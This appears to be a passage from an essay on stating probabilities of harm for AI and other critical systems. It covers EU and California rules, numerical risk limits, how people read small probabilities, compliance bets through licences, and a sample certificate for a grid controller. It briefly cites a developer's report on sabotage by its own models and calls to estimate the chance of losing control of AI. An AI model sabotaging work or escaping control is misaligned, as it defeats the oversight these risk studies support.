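For the grid, one in a million is much stricter than HSE's figure. Suppose 2 million people live in the region and a harmful blackout typically injures one. A one-in-a-million probability that anybody is injured gives each resident an average risk of 1 in 2 trillion. If the blackout would injure everyone, each resident's risk is one in a million. A certificate that omits how many people the harm event would affect is consistent with either risk.

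### What AI rules ask for

The EU's AI Act defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk they identify.

The estimate can be in words or numbers. The code's examples include a score such as "moderate" and a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Its numerical example is a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. The code doesn't require a company to specify what its percentage range means or what period it covers. A range of "0.1–1%" could be a credible interval, the range of the company's experts' opinions, or the lower and upper probabilities from a credal set, and it could describe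 the risk in one year or over the model's lifetime.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, companies normally define tiers by what a model can do, and they may add risk estimates. They must include a safety margin for uncertainty, and the European Commission gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one source of that uncertainty. That would be a good reason to examine cases like the Space Shuttle. The code lists "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as one of eight examples of safety mitigations, so a company could use guaranteed safe AI but doesn't have to.

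Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, these estimates can be probability distributions, and companies must justify them by stating their assumptions and uncertainties. A regulator could reasonably ask companies to justify an estimate of harm in the same way.

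Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, a catastrophic risk must be a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. HSE also uses a threshold of 50 people, but it counts only deaths and attaches a frequency. SB 53 gives no frequency, so developers and courts have to decide how probable a risk must be to count as "material".

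Companies' own reports have tended to use words as well. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". That is an honest way to express a judgement that nobody has derived from a model. But a reader can't tell whether it means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and it gives no number that later events could show to be wrong.

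None of these three documents requires a numerical probability of harm, so the question of which reading to use has hardly arisen yet in AI regulation.

### Whether AI should have a numerical limit

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to encode society's risk criteria, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. They suggest limits on how often events of each size may happen. Together these limits form a "societal risk curve", and HSE's criterion for 50 deaths is one point on such a curve. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has also urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of an advanced system, much as Compton did for the bomb.

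In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies define limits on risk and use them to help set limits on capabilities, but rely mainly on the capability limits when making decisions. They argue that estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to determine those decisions directly.

This seems right for present general-purpose models, which have nothing like the grid's list of theories. Still, a capability limit depends on an unstated probability. Anyone who permits every model that fails a test of its ability to help with biological weapons assumes that such models rarely help cause an attack. A stated risk limit lets others see and criticise that assumption, even if the risk estimate is poor.

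A numerical limit can also do harm if developers learn to produce the required number. As the earlier examples showed, they could do this in many ways, for example by choosing a favourable prior, consulting fewer experts or leaving an alarm disconnected. The FAA's approach is a useful precedent because it uses the calculation to supplement engineering judgement and rules such as the ban on catastrophic single failures.

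### How people read the numbers

Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce people's trust in them. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Some participants saw a figure, such as an unemployment rate, with a numerical range around it. They recognised the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more.

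This is a good argument for publishing ranges, though the ranges in the experiments were fairly narrow. The grid's range runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, and people may react differently when the upper end is ten thousand times the lower.

Words are a poor substitute for such small numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns probabilities to verbal terms, so that "very unlikely" means below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu, Han-Hui Por and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities these terms conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but less so when the numbers appeared beside the words. Even if everyone read the terms as intended, they would be too coarse for the grid, because the lowest category covers everything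 below 1%, and 1% is ten thousand times the limit.

Several experiments found that the same medical risk seems larger to people when it is written as "1 in 12" than as "10 in 120". In *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (2014), Miroslav Sirota, Marie Juanchich and colleagues repeated the comparison five times, and three of the results were not statistically significant. When they combined their results with the earlier experiments, for a total of 1,131 participants, they found a real but moderate effect of 0.42 standard deviations. A developer comparing two controllers should therefore use the same denominator for both, such as "2 in a million" and "100 in a million", instead of "1 in 500,000" and "1 in 10,000".

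Answer formats can have far larger effects when people estimate tiny probabilities themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the format of the question shifted the public's estimates of extinction risk by orders of magnitude. One likely reason is that people who have to give a percentage tend to choose whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero, 1%, is ten thousand times one in a million. Regulators who ask the public what risk it would accept, or ask experts for priors, could get very different answers by changing the answer format.

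An Open University course on risk points out that it is also hard to convey that a one-in-a-million figure may be an upper bound, with the actual risk probably much lower and possibly zero. That is a fair description of a deliberately cautious estimate, but it would be dangerous to read every figure preceded by "below" this way. The earlier controller with two theories had a 99% credible bound of 1 in a billion but a predictive probability of 1 in 100,000, so anyone who assumed that the actual risk was even lower than the bound would have been badly misled.

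Pictures of many identical systems can also mislead. The grid's predictive probability of 2.1 in a million suggests a million grids, two of which are harmed each year. But if the storm theory is true of all of them, about 100 would be harmed, and if either milder theory is true, probably none would be. The earlier comparison with drawing a red ball from an urn is safer because it describes the engineers' uncertainty about one grid.

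### Making developers bet on compliance

Instead of trying to interpret developers' claims, a regulator could make developers bet on them, through the entry fees and licences that Singh and colleagues propose. Call the fee C. A licence π sets how much the developer can earn, up to a cap R, depending on the later evidence z. The regulator lists all the probability distributions of evidence that would break the rule, 𝒫₀, and allows only licences for which

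max E_P[π(z)] ≤ C, taken over every P in 𝒫₀

A developer who breaks the rule then can't expect to profit. If every developer who complies is also to have a profitable licence, 𝒫₀ must be a credal set. This set contains the kinds of behaviour the regulator forbids, whereas elsewhere in this discussion a credal set represents engineers' uncertainty.

Suppose controllers must mishandle fewer than 1 in 100 disturbances. A developer pays a £10 million fee for a licence, which pays out £200 million only if the controller handles 300 independent disturbances correctly. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100 succeeds with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the expected payment is £9.8 million, which is less than the fee. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of success is 74% and the expected payment is £148 million.

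This is a hypothesis test in financial form. A controller that breaks the rule can win the full payment with probability at most 5%, which is the fee divided by the cap. By the rule of three, a limit of one in a million would need about three million trials instead of 300.

Requiring a credal set can change which developers profit from a licence. In one experiment, a regulator banned three distributions over three outcomes. Each gave two outcomes a probability of 0.35 and the third 0.30. A developer chose among the three distributions at random, which made all the outcomes equally likely. The licence was profitable for this developer when the regulator tested only against the three banned distributions, but not when the regulator tested against every mixture of them.

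Checklists, in which failing any one item counts as a violation, usually have the same weakness. The regulator can add all the mixtures to the forbidden set, but this also excludes some developers who comply. The regulator could instead replace the checklist with a limit on a weighted average, which would let good results on one item make up for bad results on another. That might be acceptable for errors on different groups of photographs, but harder to defend for a controller that caused fewer blackouts and more fires.

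The basic version of the scheme also assumes that developers know how their systems behave. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, and would willingly have paid the fee. Bets discourage developers who know that their systems are unsafe, but do much less to discourage those who are sincerely overconfident. The Shuttle's history suggests that such overconfidence is at least as serious a problem.

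### A model certificate for the grid

The grid's predictive probability of 2.1 in a million exceeds the original limit, so the following certificate uses a limit of 3 in a million.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probability of the harm event is below 3 in a million. The calculated value is 2.1 in a million. |
| Event | At least one of the region's 2 million residents is injured in a blackout that the controller caused, and would not have been injured had the controller done nothing. |
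| Period and system | One year of operation of one grid, with the present version of the software. |
| Reading | A predictive probability. It is the credence of someone who accepts the model and priors below, and not an observed frequency. |
| Model class | Three theories: independent failures (1 in 100 million per year), a shared software fault (2 in 10 million) and storms (1 in 10,000). |
| Prior | 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. With 0.01 on storms the result would be 0.25 in a million, and with 0.30 it would be 7.4 in a million. |
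| Evidence | A ten-year trial with no harm and no disturbance that cut off two districts at once. Before the trial, the probability was 10 in a million. If one harm event had occurred in an otherwise identical trial, it would now be about 97 in a million. |
| Harm rate | 98% credence that it is at most 2 in 10 million per year, and 2% credence that it is 1 in 10,000. |
| Without weights on the theories | The probability is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000, so the claim fails for anyone who rejects the priors. |
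| Not included | Attacks on the controller, and any other cause of harm outside the three theories. |
| Other grids | Grids with the same software or weather may share the same danger, so nobody should multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. |
| Recalculation | The developer must recalculate the figure if the software changes, if anyone is injured, or if a disturbance cuts off two districts at once. |
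| In plain words | "We think an injury this year is about as likely as drawing one of two red balls from an urn of a million. Most of that risk comes from storms, which we understand least." |
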